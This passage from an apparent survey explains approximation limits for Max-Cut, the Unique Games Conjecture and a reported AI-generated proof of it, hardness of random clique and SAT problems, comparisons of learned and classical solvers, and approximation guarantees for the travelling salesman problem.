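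Suppose five children sit in a ring and each quarrels with both neighbours, giving five edges. A walk once around the ring ends in the group where it started, so it changes groups an even number of times, and no split can cut more than four edges. The relaxation reaches a higher total, about 4.52, by placing the vectors in a plane with neighbours 144° apart, so that each edge contributes about 0.9045. A random line cuts each edge with probability 0.8, so it cuts four edges on average. Since no split cuts more than four, every line must cut exactly four, and the algorithm finds a best split every time.

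The relaxation also lets the user check how good a cut is, because no cut can exceed the relaxation's value. In this example, the value of 4.52 proves that no split can cut five edges. In a larger network, if the relaxation gives 1,000 and a heuristic finds a cut of 960, the user knows that the cut is at least 96 per cent of the maximum, even though the heuristic has no guarantee of its own.

The guarantee improves when the best cut contains nearly all the edges. If some split cuts 99 per cent of them, the algorithm cuts at least 93.6 per cent on average. But Uriel Feige and Gideon Schechtman constructed networks where the best cut is only about 0.878 times the relaxation's value. This means no way of rounding the vectors can guarantee more than that fraction of the relaxation's value on every network, so a better general guarantee would have to start from something other than this relaxation.

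Without further assumptions, the known limit was 16/17, or about 0.941, according to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026). This limit comes from Håstad's tests and a different gadget. For ratios between 0.878 and 0.941, theorists had neither a fast algorithm nor a proof that none exists.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

In the Unique Games problem, each point of a network must receive one of k labels. Each edge has a rule by which the label at one end determines the label at the other. If the labels are the numbers 0 to 4, for example, a rule might be "the second number is three more than the first, wrapping around to 0 after 4".

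If some labelling obeys every rule, one can find it easily by picking a point, trying each label there and following the rules from edge to edge. If even the best labelling breaks 1 per cent of the rules, this method often fails, because a typical chain of 100 edges has a 63 per cent chance of containing a broken rule. In 2002, Subhash Khot conjectured that no other efficient method works either. His Unique Games Conjecture is that for every ε > 0, if the number of labels is large enough, it is NP-hard to distinguish instances in which some labelling obeys at least a fraction 1 − ε of the rules from instances in which no labelling obeys more than a fraction ε.

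Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell showed that if the conjecture is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better ratio for Max-Cut than Goemans and Williamson's, unless P = NP. They translated a Unique Games instance with k labels into a network to be cut. Each point becomes a cluster of 2ᵏ points, one for every string of k plus and minus signs. Splitting a cluster according to the third sign records that the original point has label 3.

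The edges join strings that differ in most places. A random edge joins a random string to a copy in which each sign is flipped with probability 0.845. A split by any single sign therefore cuts 84.5 per cent of the edges. Splits that depend only slightly on each sign cut fewer. A split by whether most of the signs are plus cuts about 74.2 per cent, and the Majority Is Stablest theorem shows that no other split of this kind does noticeably better. Both percentages appear in the 133.6° row of the table, and their ratio is again 0.878.

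The edges actually run between clusters, and the signs are reordered to match the rules of the Unique Games instance. If some labelling obeys nearly all the rules, splitting each cluster by the sign for its label cuts nearly 84.5 per cent of the edges. Any split that cuts noticeably more than 74.2 per cent must depend heavily on a few signs in many clusters. Choosing labels from those signs gives a labelling that obeys more than a fraction ε of the rules. An algorithm with a ratio above 0.878 could therefore distinguish the two kinds of Unique Games instance.

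The conjecture has similar consequences for many other problems, including vertex cover, where the aim is to choose as few points as possible so that every edge has at least one chosen end. A simple algorithm repeatedly picks an edge with neither end chosen and chooses both ends. It never chooses more than twice as many points as necessary. If the conjecture is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed ratio below 2 unless P = NP.

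In 2008, Prasad Raghavendra generalised the Max-Cut result to all constraint satisfaction problems, where the aim is to satisfy as many rules as possible, each involving only a few variables. If the conjecture is true, a standard form of semidefinite programming gives the best ratio for all of them, and a more capable AI could not improve on it. The computer scientist Boaz Barak told Quanta Magazine (2018) that Raghavendra's result would remove the need for a new creative idea for each problem in this large class.

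Specialists disagreed about whether the conjecture was true. In 2010, Sanjeev Arora, Barak and David Steurer found a subexponential algorithm for Unique Games, which many took as a sign that the problem might be easier than Khot thought. The main evidence for the conjecture was a proof, completed in 2018 by Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra, that it is NP-hard to distinguish instances where some labelling obeys half the rules from instances where no labelling obeys more than a fraction ε of them. As recently as July 2026, *Mathematics of Data Science* described the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a family of stronger relaxations, as one of the strongest candidates for refuting the conjecture.

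### A claimed proof and a race to publish

On 11 September 2026, Minzer heard that OpenAI might have proved the conjecture, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). He and two MIT doctoral students, Yumou Fei and Shuo Wang, had proved a related result after years of work on the subject but had not finished writing it up. Three days later they posted a 95-page preprint, *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (Wang, 2026), noting that the mathematics was complete but the presentation still needed work. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) calls the result a milestone in its own right.

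In a 4-to-1 game, up to four labels at one end of an edge may require the same label at the other. Following rules from edge to edge no longer works under this looser rule, and the preprint's result holds even when some labelling obeys every rule. One consequence is that colouring the points of a network so that the ends of every edge differ remains hard when one accepts many more colours than necessary. Even if three colours are enough, it is NP-hard to find a valid colouring with any fixed number of colours, such as a million.

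OpenAI released its proof on 6 October, among 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Unique Games proof seems to have been a by-product. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), a survey of 38 of the problems, reports that it arose as a subgoal when someone asked the model about the ratio that basic semidefinite programming achieves.

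The claimed theorem is a gap reduction from 3-SAT to Unique Games. For any fixed ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, the reduction converts a 3-SAT formula into a Unique Games instance in polynomial time. If the formula is satisfiable, some labelling obeys at least a fraction 1 − ε of the instance's rules; otherwise, no labelling obeys more than a fraction δ of them. The number of labels depends only on ε and δ.

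According to Xie, the main new idea is a gadget that stores a short label inside a much longer string of bits. A decoding rule recovers the label, and randomly disturbing the string rarely changes the result. But any sufficiently varied collection of parity checks, which test whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd, detects the disturbance at least one eighth of the time. Assignments that encode a genuine label therefore pass the test, while those that mix too many parities fail. This makes a theorem by Khot, Minzer and Safra applicable to the problem, and the rest of the argument mostly combines known methods. Xie found no earlier gadget of this kind.

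The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he was "pretty sure" the proof was correct because it had a Lean certificate. He also quoted messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for much of her career. She found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She said that its citations were often irrelevant and that it used earlier results without explaining how they could apply despite known impossibility results. When she asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra what the central gadget was supposed to guarantee, the model had to combine claims from all over the paper to answer. She called the construction "alien craziness", but did not say it was wrong.

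Moshkovitz also reported that OpenAI's work includes direct proofs of the best possible limits for Max-Cut and all constraint satisfaction problems, without using the Unique Games Conjecture. If these proofs are correct, they establish the 0.878 limit for Max-Cut, which would also follow from the Unique Games proof combined with the published argument of Khot and his colleagues. The two derivations may share some of the same new techniques, so an error could affect both.

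The Lean development for Unique Games has 475 files. Xie reports that it covers the full statement and proves the PCP theorem, Håstad's theorem about three-bit tests, and the theorem of Khot, Minzer and Safra from scratch. It is less clear how much of the direct work on Max-Cut the computer has checked. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists OpenAI's note on the scope of the formalisation under the title "The Unique Games Conjecture and optimal approximation thresholds", which suggests that the files cover some of those limits too.

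People still have to check that the formal statement matches the Unique Games Conjecture. This takes much less work than reading the proof, because the definition of the problem is only a few lines long. The hardest part to check is probably the definition of a polynomial-time reduction, since a mistake there could make the theorem trivial. Xie did not compile the Lean files, and OpenAI's catalogue marked their review status as "unchecked".

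Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 repaired ones among the other results in the release within four days, and noted that 42 per cent of the results had complete Lean certificates. Huxiu attributes the withdrawals to a sign error. A certificate can also be valid without matching the paper it accompanies. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found such a mismatch in OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, though Hansen thought the Lean version did solve that problem. A mismatch in the Unique Games work would make the paper less useful for understanding why the conjecture is true, but would not by itself cast doubt on the Lean proof.

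Specialists have not settled on whether to call the Unique Games statement a conjecture or a theorem. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (October 2026) still calls it a conjecture. Fortnow and Gasarch's blog dialogue *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book that is a sequel* (8 November 2026) mentions a chapter on the "Unique Games Conj--uh, uh, Theorem". As of early December 2026, the claimed theorem has a Lean certificate but has not been peer reviewed. The certificate makes it more likely than not that the conjecture is true, and that 0.878 is the limit for Max-Cut if P ≠ NP.

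### Gadgets found by machine

AI systems had already helped to prove smaller limits on approximation by searching for gadgets. For Max-Cut, a gadget is a small network that represents one of Håstad's three-bit tests, with points for the three bits, some extra points and weighted edges. If the bits pass the test, some placement of the extra points cuts edges of total weight w, and if they fail, every placement cuts at most w − 1. When half the tests fail, the best average weight per test falls from w to w − 1/2. The ratio of these two weights is a limit on approximation, and the limit is stronger when w is smaller.

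In the 1990s, Luca Trevisan, Gregory Sorkin, Madhu Sudan and David Williamson used computers to find optimal gadgets by linear programming. For Max-Cut, the average w was 8.5, which gives the limit of 8/8.5 = 16/17. More complicated problems have too many possible gadgets to search this way.

*Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve to Max-3-Cut and Max-4-Cut, the versions of maximum cut with three and four groups. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps those that score best. For Max-4-Cut, the gadget it found lowered the ratio known to be NP-hard to achieve from 0.9883 to 0.987. For Max-3-Cut, it lowered the best limit from this type of gadget from 0.9853 to 0.9649, but a specially designed PCP had already given a lower limit of 16/17, or about 0.941.

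Scoring a gadget is slow because a program may have to try every placement of the extra points, and the number of placements grows exponentially with the number of points. AlphaEvolve also rewrote the scoring program, in some cases making it 10,000 times faster, so larger gadgets became practical. The output is easy to trust because a simple program can check the finished gadget by brute force and the rest of the proof is standard.

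By November 2026, an AI system could also do most of the remaining work. *Improved NP-Hardness of Approximation for Max-3-Cut and for Max-k-Cut with Small k* (2026) states that Claude proposed the main ideas, including the gadget families, and proved the main theorem. Claude also wrote the search programs, reviewed the literature and drafted the whole paper. Other AI agents and separate programs checked the claims.

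These limits are far above what known algorithms guarantee. The best known guarantee for Max-3-Cut is about 0.836, and the older methods don't settle whether an algorithm can achieve a ratio between that and 0.941. If OpenAI's proof is right, Raghavendra's theorem closes such gaps for every constraint satisfaction problem, including Max-3-Cut. In that case, a better gadget could at most approach the limit that semidefinite programming sets.

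### Instances that are easier than the limit

These theorems limit only guarantees that hold for every possible instance, so they don't tell us how well an algorithm will do on the instances people meet in practice. For example, engineers check the design of computer chips with programs called SAT solvers, which can satisfy every clause of formulas with millions of variables despite Håstad's theorem. The formulas that make approximation hard come from a PCP reduction, and there is no known reason to expect formulas from chip designs to resemble them.

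Networks often have structure that makes them easier to cut. If a network can be drawn without edges crossing, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the best cut exactly. If no point has more than three edges, Eran Halperin, Dror Livnat and Uri Zwick's algorithm guarantees a ratio of 0.9326. Unique Games also becomes easier on some networks. *unique games a three act play* (2010) describes Konstantin and Yury Makarychev's polynomial-time approximation algorithm for expanders, which are networks with no bottlenecks. The algorithm requires that some labelling obey nearly all the rules.

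Some proven limits are also too weak to matter to a user. For vertex cover on networks where no point has more than three edges, Gasarch gives a limit of 145/144. An algorithm that came close to this limit would choose at most about 0.7 per cent more points than necessary.

In OpenAI's reduction, the number of labels and the exponent in the size of the output grow like a tower of powers, 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 and so on, as the permitted error shrinks. Xie points out that this growth is why the claimed theorem can be consistent with the subexponential algorithm of Arora, Barak and Steurer. Translating even a small 3-SAT formula would produce a Unique Games instance far too large to store. The theorem therefore does not rule out an algorithm that beats 0.878 in a reasonable time on every network with up to a million points.

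## Random graphs and random formulas: when typical instances are hard

The limits on approximating Max-Cut and 3-SAT come from instances that people may never meet by accident, so AI might still find good approximations for the instances they do meet. One way to test this is to choose instances at random. Some problems then become easy to approximate, but for others, every fast method that people have tried falls well short of the best solution.

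### Cliques in a random graph

In a club with n members, some pairs are friends. A clique is a group whose members are all friends with one another, and the clique problem is to find the largest one. The independent set problem is to find the largest group in which no two members are friends, which is the clique problem with friends and strangers swapped.

In the worst case, polynomial-time algorithms can barely approximate the largest clique. Håstad proved in the 1990s that, in a network of n members, they cannot guarantee a clique within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the largest for any ε > 0, and David Zuckerman later showed that this needs no assumption beyond P ≠ NP. With a million members and ε = 0.1, the factor is about 250,000. Picking any single member gives a clique within a factor of n, and polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee hardly anything better.

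Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair of members are friends. A greedy search picks any member, discards everyone who isn't that member's friend, and repeats this with those who remain until nobody is left. Each pick discards about half the remaining candidates, so the search finds a clique of about log₂ n members in a club of n, or about 20 in a club of a million.

For very large n, the largest clique has about 2 log₂ n members. For n = 1,000,000 this gives 40, which is too high because the formula leaves out smaller terms that still matter at this size. The expected number of cliques of a given size is the number of groups of that size times the probability that all the pairs in a group are friends. With a million people, it is about 130 for groups of 33 and less than 0.001 for groups of 34, so the largest clique almost certainly has 33 members.

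The objection about worst cases is therefore partly right. Greedy search finds a clique about 60 per cent of the best possible size here, and about half as n grows, far better than any guarantee for arbitrary clubs. In 1976, Richard Karp asked whether a polynomial-time algorithm could beat log₂ n by any constant factor, for example by finding cliques of 1.01 log₂ n members. Gamarnik (2021), in *The Overlap Gap Property*, calls the question embarrassing, partly because the best known algorithm is so naive. The question is still open, according to Le, Pavan and colleagues (2026), in *Cliques, Quasi-Cliques, and Bicliques in Random Graphs*.

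At a fixed size, extra computing does help. After ten greedy choices in the club of a million, about 977 candidates remain. The largest clique among them should have 15 members, and a good program can find it by exhaustive search within minutes, giving a clique of 25 instead of 20. But as n grows, a polynomial-time algorithm can exhaustively search only an ever smaller fraction of the club, and the gain becomes negligible compared with log₂ n.

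Le and colleagues found a faster algorithm for finding cliques with more than log₂ n members. It finds a clique of (1 + η) log₂ n members in about n^(½η² log₂ n) steps, whereas the best earlier method took about n^(½ log₂ n), even for small η. The algorithm makes random greedy choices until the clique has nearly log₂ n members, then tries to extend it. From then on, each addition roughly halves the chance of finding another member. The chance of adding η log₂ n more is therefore about 2^(−½(η log₂ n)²), and the running time is roughly the number of attempts needed. For a clique 10 per cent larger than log₂ n, the exponent is a hundred times smaller than the earlier method's, but it still grows with n, so the algorithm does not run in polynomial time.

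Changing the problem can make it much easier. Le and colleagues cite an adapted greedy search that finds a group of 2 log₂ n members in which at least 95.1 per cent of pairs are friends. They also study a version with two clubs, counting only friendships between the clubs. The aim is to choose a group from each club so that everyone in one group is friends with everyone in the other. When the groups must be the same size, known fast methods again reach only half the optimum. But if one group must be much larger than log₂ n, a simple greedy search makes the other almost as large as possible.

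In a related problem, someone hides a clique in the random club by making 200 members all friends with one another. No natural clique has more than about 33 members, so a search with unlimited time would find the group. Polynomial-time methods can find hidden groups whose size is at least proportional to √n, and √n is 1,000 here. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for groups that grow more slowly than √n, and cryptographers have built schemes on the assumption that none exists.

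Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not settle Karp's question. For lattices, Regev's theorem turns a fast algorithm for typical instances into one for the hardest instances. Gamarnik would like a similar theorem for cliques, but considers it beyond current techniques.

### The overlap gap property

The club of a million has, on average, about 1.3 trillion cliques of 31 members. The expected number of pairs of these cliques that share between 11 and 23 members is only about 0.03, so almost certainly every pair shares either at most 10 members or at least 24.

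This is an example of the overlap gap property. A problem has it if any two solutions above a certain quality are either close together or far apart, never at a distance in between. Physicists studying disordered materials and mathematicians studying random formulas discovered the pattern, and Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan were the first to use it to prove that certain algorithms fail.

The proof applies to stable algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when the input changes slightly. If a stable algorithm always found cliques of nearly the largest size, we could run it on a random club, then redo the coin toss for one pair of members at a time, running the algorithm again after each toss. Once every pair has a new toss, the club is unrelated to the original one, so the first and last cliques share few members. Because the algorithm is stable, the overlap with the first clique shrinks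 in small steps and must at some point fall inside the gap. But for large n, the overlap between a clique of nearly the largest size in the original club and one in a partly changed club never falls inside the gap, so no such algorithm can exist.

In this form, the argument covers only cliques larger than about 1.71 log₂ n, because below that size there are pairs of cliques with every degree of overlap. To extend the argument down to log₂ n, theorists compare many cliques at once and show that certain patterns of overlap among them never occur.

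Researchers first worked this out for independent sets in sparse random networks, where each point has d neighbours on average. For large d, the largest independent set contains about 2(ln d)/d of all the points, and fast algorithms find sets half that size. Mustazee Rahman and Bálint Virág proved that no local algorithm, meaning one that chooses whether to include each point using only information from within a fixed number of steps, can do better. This also limits graph neural networks, which pass information between neighbouring points one step per layer. If the number of layers stays fixed while the network of points grows, no training can make them find sets larger than half the maximum size.

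*Hardness of Random Optimization Problems for Boolean Circuits* (2020) extended this kind of limit to other methods, including shallow circuits and algorithms that compute each part of their output with a low-degree polynomial. Such polynomials can approximate many of the best methods for random problems. Gamarnik thinks the limits may well apply to all polynomial-time algorithms, though a proof is far off (*Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel*, 2025).

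Known exceptions include large random systems of Håstad's odd-or-even tests on three bits, which are equations in binary arithmetic. These systems can have the overlap gap property, yet Gaussian elimination, the standard method for linear equations, solves them quickly whenever a solution exists. Researchers mostly dismissed this example because of its unusual algebraic structure.

In *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property*, Li and Schramm (2024) found an exception that is harder to dismiss, the problem of finding the shortest route between two points in a random network. Two nearly shortest routes are either identical or share few links. If they shared about half their links, they would form a short loop near one end, and short loops are rare there. Yet a standard algorithm finds the shortest route quickly. The algorithm is unstable, since removing a single link can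 make it switch to an entirely different route.

Li and Schramm also point out that the older proofs ruled out only algorithms that almost never fail. A 2025 result by Brice Huang and Mark Sellke largely removes this limitation for several problems, including cliques. But nobody knows how to find even cliques of 0.9 log₂ n members with polynomials of the degree that theorists usually consider, although greedy search finds cliques of that size easily. If the polynomials can't find them, a proof that the polynomials fail above log₂ n is little evidence that other algorithms fail there too.

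The overlap gap property is still useful evidence of hardness because, for many unrelated problems, it appears at or near the point where known algorithms stop working. The only other evidence that large cliques in random graphs are hard to find is fifty years of failed attempts. Failed attempts were also the main evidence for the exponential time hypothesis, which AI systems now seem to have refuted.

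### Near-optimal solutions for a random problem

Some random problems have no such barrier. Suppose every pair of people in a group has a random score, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The aim is to split the group into two teams so as to maximize the total score of pairs on the same team minus the total score of pairs on different teams. Physicists call this the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model and use it to study spin glasses, magnetic materials with conflicting internal forces. For arbitrary scores, the problem is NP-hard.

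Giorgio Parisi worked out the best achievable total for a large group in 1980, and Michel Talagrand proved the formula in 2006. Neither result shows how to find the teams. Andrea Montanari later found a polynomial-time algorithm that, for typical scores, reaches any chosen fraction of the optimum below 100 per cent. Its guarantee relies on a widely believed conjecture, which implies that pairs of nearly optimal divisions exist at every intermediate distance.

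The algorithm gives each person a number between −1 and 1, with −1 for one team and 1 for the other. All the numbers start at 0. The algorithm then changes them in many small steps, each in the direction that raises the total most among those at right angles to the previous steps. By the end, nearly all the numbers are close to −1 or 1, and rounding them gives the teams.

If the random scores belong to groups of four people instead of pairs, a gap appears. The same approach then stops at a total below the best possible, and Huang and Sellke proved that no stable algorithm can beat that total. Algorithms can thus find near-optimal solutions for one random problem but apparently not for a closely related one.

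### Satisfiability in practice

Satisfiability has the widest range between easy and hard instances. To check a chip or software, engineers translate the question "Can this design ever fail?" into a formula, which a SAT solver often settles in minutes, even with millions of variables.

Most modern solvers use a method called conflict-driven clause learning. Take a formula that includes these clauses:

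- not-a or b
- not-a or c
- not-b or not-c

The solver first sets a to true. The first clause then forces b to be true, and the second forces c to be true, which violates the third. The solver traces the conflict back to its cause and adds a new clause, "not-a", which prevents it from setting a to true again. In a large formula, one learned clause can rule out an enormous number of assignments. The solver also tracks which variables recently caused conflicts and tries those first.

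This works well on industrial formulas because their variables are closely linked. In a chip, the inputs determine every other signal, so a few guesses can fix the values of thousands of variables. Many of these formulas also consist of parts that interact little, so a conflict has a short explanation. Theorists still can't reliably predict which formulas will be easy.

Random 3-SAT formulas have no such structure. Their difficulty depends mainly on the number of clauses per variable. When the number of variables is large, nearly all random formulas with fewer than about 4.27 clauses per variable are satisfiable, and nearly all with more are unsatisfiable. Formulas near this threshold are the hardest. Solvers that must either find a solution or prove that none exists typically stall on unsatisfiable ones with only several hundred variables.

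If the formula is satisfiable and the user only wants a solution, other heuristics do much better and can still satisfy very large random formulas at about 4.2 clauses per variable. The gap between the formulas that have solutions and those that known algorithms can solve widens as the number of variables in each clause, k, grows. For large k, solutions exist up to about 2ᵏ ln 2 clauses per variable, but the best algorithms with proven performance work only up to about 2ᵏ(ln k)/k. For k = 10, these expressions give about 710 and 236. Gamarnik explains that when k is large, a version of the overlap gap property stops stable algorithms at the lower of these two densities.

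Some highly regular formulas are hard too. The pigeonhole formula for n holes encodes the claim that n + 1 pigeons each have a hole and no two share one. Simple counting shows that this is impossible. With 20 holes, the formula has only 420 variables, but a standard solver will almost certainly fail to prove it unsatisfiable.

The reason is a theorem that Armin Haken proved in 1985 about resolution, the rule that clause learning relies on. Resolution combines "A or x" with "B or not-x" to give "A or B". In the example above, combining the first and third clauses gives "not-a or not-c", and combining that with the second gives "not-a". When a standard solver reports that a formula is unsatisfiable, its record of learned clauses amounts to a proof by resolution. Haken proved that the shortest resolution proof for the pigeonhole formula grows exponentially with the number of holes. Even a neural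 network that chose the best variable at each step could not give the solver a shorter proof. In 1988, Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved a similar bound for unsatisfiable random formulas.

These bounds do not depend on P ≠ NP, but they apply only to resolution. A solver that can count, or use the fact that all the pigeons are interchangeable, has a short proof of the pigeonhole formula. The winner of the main track in the 2026 SAT Competition, satsuma-iter+kissat, combines the clause-learning solver Kissat with a tool that looks for symmetries.

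KIT (2026) reports that this solver solved 276 formulas on a single processor core, with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. Another program, mallob-quick, solved 300 on 32 cores with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 301 on 800 cores with a limit of 200 seconds each. The 800-core set-up allowed five times as much computing per formula as the 32-core one but solved only one more.

### Graph neural networks and greedy search

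Learned solvers have a mixed record on these problems, and a dispute in Nature Machine Intelligence shows how much their assessment depends on which methods they are compared with. In 2022, Martin Schuetz, Kyle Brubaker and Helmut Katzgraber published a method that uses a graph neural network to solve optimisation problems, including maximum independent set. The network gives each point a number between 0 and 1, roughly the probability of including it. The method trains the network only on the graph the user wants to solve, using a formula that rewards large numbers and penalises pairs of neighbours that both have large numbers. It then rounds the numbers to 0 or 1. Schuetz and his colleagues claimed that the method matched or beat existing solvers and could handle problems with millions of variables.

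Maria Chiara Angelini and Federico Ricci-Tersenghi objected in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms* (2022). They compared the network with a greedy algorithm that repeatedly picks the point with the fewest remaining neighbours, adds it to the independent set, and deletes it and its neighbours from the graph. The greedy algorithm found much larger independent sets and, on graphs with a million points, was about 10,000 times faster. Stefan Boettcher made a similar criticism of the Max-Cut results after finding that a greedy algorithm beat the network on that problem too.

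Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023) replied that Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi had singled out an unrepresentative problem. Greedy algorithms do well on sparse graphs, where each point has few neighbours, so they are not a fair baseline for every problem. The reply cites later work on graph colouring in which the networks showed potential to beat greedy algorithms, especially on dense graphs. Their reply to Boettcher adds that he had equated the whole approach with one basic type of network, and that more advanced types exist.

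These are reasonable arguments for further research, but they don't justify the original claim, because the 2022 paper itself used sparse random graphs to show how well the method worked. Classical methods have also done better in later comparisons. *Unrealized Expectations* (2025) tested several newer AI methods for maximum independent set, and none beat the best classical solver, which ran on a single processor. Some did about as well as the simple greedy algorithm.

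### A benchmark of hard random problems

Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi had complained that the field lacked standard tests on really hard instances. In February 2026, they and several colleagues published one in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Skenderi, Buffoni et al., 2026). They generated random formulas with three or four variables per clause, and random graphs to colour with three or five colours. They varied the number of constraints per variable so that the instances ranged from easy to impossible. Many earlier tests had used only three variables per clause or three colours, which are easier for known algorithms.

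The researchers trained the networks on instances with 16 to 256 variables, using 168,000 formulas for 3-SAT. They tested the networks on new instances of the same sizes and on larger ones. Running the networks for more steps on larger instances improved the results. The overlap gap theorem no longer applied to these runs, because it covers only networks with a fixed number of layers.

The table compares two neural networks, NeuroSAT and QuerySAT, with two classical heuristics that start from a random assignment and change one variable at a time. Simulated annealing accepts many harmful changes at first and fewer later. Focused Metropolis search changes only variables in currently false clauses. The first two columns of figures show the share of satisfiable formulas with up to 256 variables that each method solved. The last two show the estimated number of clauses per variable above which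 each method fails on very large formulas.

| Method | 3-SAT solved | 4-SAT solved | 3-SAT limit | 4-SAT limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 84.5% | 47.5% | 3.8 | 8.1 or less |
| QuerySAT | 92.4% | 66.6% | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| Simulated annealing | 98.8% | 82.6% | 4.1 | 9.5 |
| Focused Metropolis search | 99.98% | 95.2% | 4.2 | 9.8 |

Large random formulas have solutions up to 4.267 clauses per variable for 3-SAT and 9.931 for 4-SAT. QuerySAT comes close to the classical methods on 3-SAT but falls well behind on 4-SAT. On five-colouring, a variant of the disputed 2022 network fails on large graphs once points have more than about 11.4 neighbours on average. Valid colourings exist up to about 13.7 neighbours, and focused Metropolis search finds them up to 13.0.

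The networks were also slower. On 3-SAT formulas with 1,024 variables, NeuroSAT took 15 seconds on average and QuerySAT took 134, not counting training, while focused Metropolis search took less than two seconds.

The scoring somewhat favours focused Metropolis search. Skenderi and colleagues counted a formula as satisfiable only if one of the tested methods had solved it, and most of the known solutions came from much longer runs of that search. This does not affect the limits for large formulas. The test also leaves out newer learned solvers (NeuroSAT dates from 2019), so it does not rule out a better network. It does show that the methods these networks learned do not carry over well from small formulas to large ones. Learned route planners have the same difficulty.

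### Solvers written by AI

AI systems have done better when they write the solver instead of acting as one. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, an NVIDIA system in which language models repeatedly revise an entire SAT solver. It started with five human-written solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. In each of about 70 rounds, one model planned changes and another edited the code. The system then checked the new solver's answers and timed it on the 2024 competition formulas.

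Yu and colleagues then ran the three best versions on the 2025 competition formulas, which the system had not used. The versions solved 347, 345 and 344 formulas, while the human-designed winner of that competition solved 334. These figures come from the researchers' own computers; the winner's official score was 327. The best version solved about 4 per cent more formulas than the winner, and it builds on decades of human work. People also wrote the initial rules that guided the models, and the system did consistently worse without them. The checks caught four versions that gave wrong answers or invalid proofs and 11 that crashed on some formulas.

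A more limited system called AutoSAT lets language models rewrite only a solver's heuristics, such as the rule for choosing the next variable. Yiwen Sun and colleagues report that it beat MiniSat, an older solver, on 12 of 19 sets of formulas, but Kissat, a much stronger one, on only four.

In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had an AI agent write a complete solver without any human-written code. The solver handles formulas that also contain equations between unknown functions, and it was competitive on standard benchmarks. The agent used a known algorithm and could not get the solver to produce complete proofs for every unsatisfiable formula.

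None of these projects changes how the running time grows on pigeonhole formulas or unsatisfiable random ones, as long as the solver relies on resolution. The algorithm behind OpenAI's claimed refutation of the exponential time hypothesis would have to go beyond resolution, because its stated running time, for large enough n, is less than the length of the shortest resolution proof for a typical unsatisfiable random formula. Specialists are still reviewing that claim, and the algorithm would be useless at the sizes where today's solvers get stuck.

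## The travelling salesman problem: where approximation works well

Learned route planners face stronger competition than networks that solve random formulas do, because people have been improving route-planning programs since the 1950s. In the travelling salesman problem, a salesman must visit each of n cities once and return home by the shortest route. The problem is NP-hard, but for thousands of cities, ordinary programs routinely find tours at most 1 per cent longer than the shortest.

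### Guarantees for different kinds of distance

Air fares differ from distances on a map because a direct ticket can cost more than two tickets with a stop on the way. If the "distances" can be arbitrary like this, no useful guarantee is possible unless P = NP. The proof uses another NP-hard problem, deciding whether a network has a Hamiltonian cycle, which is a round trip along its edges that visits every point exactly once.

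We can turn a network of 100 points into a travelling salesman problem by treating each point as a city and setting the distance between two cities to 1 if an edge joins them and to a million if not. If the network has a Hamiltonian cycle, the shortest tour has length 100. If it has none, every tour includes at least one long link and is longer than a million. An algorithm that always found a tour at most 10,000 times as long as the shortest would therefore reveal whether the network has a Hamiltonian cycle. Replacing the million with a larger number rules out larger ratios in the same way. The survey *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems* points out that if distances can be zero, even deciding whether the shortest tour has length zero is NP-hard, so no ratio is achievable.

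On a map, a detour through a third city is never shorter than going direct (the triangle inequality), so skipping a city never lengthens a tour. In 1976, Nicos Christofides used this to guarantee a tour at most 3/2 times as long as the shortest. His algorithm starts with the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the cities. The tree is no longer than the shortest tour, because deleting one link from a tour leaves the cities connected. Walking around the tree uses every link twice, which guarantees only a ratio of 2. The salesman can walk along every link just once only if every city has an even number of links. The algorithm therefore pairs up the cities that have an odd number and links each pair, keeping the total length of the new links as small as possible.

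These extra links are together at most half as long as the shortest tour. Stopping only at the odd cities doesn't lengthen that tour, and taking alternate links of the resulting tour gives two pairings, the shorter of which is at most half its length. The tree and the pairing together are then at most 3/2 times as long as the shortest tour.

Computer scientists tried for nearly half a century to improve on this, according to Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Break Traveling Salesperson Record* (2020). The first algorithm to succeed, from *A (Slightly) Improved Approximation Algorithm for Metric TSP* (Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan, 2024), uses a random tree instead of the shortest one and lowers the ratio by about 10⁻³⁶. An unrefereed preprint, *A Sharper Explicit Bound on the Subtour-LP Integrality Gap for Metric TSP* (September 2026), claims a reduction of about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ from a closer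 analysis of the same algorithm. If the shortest tour were as long as the observable universe is wide, this would improve the guarantee by about two millimetres.

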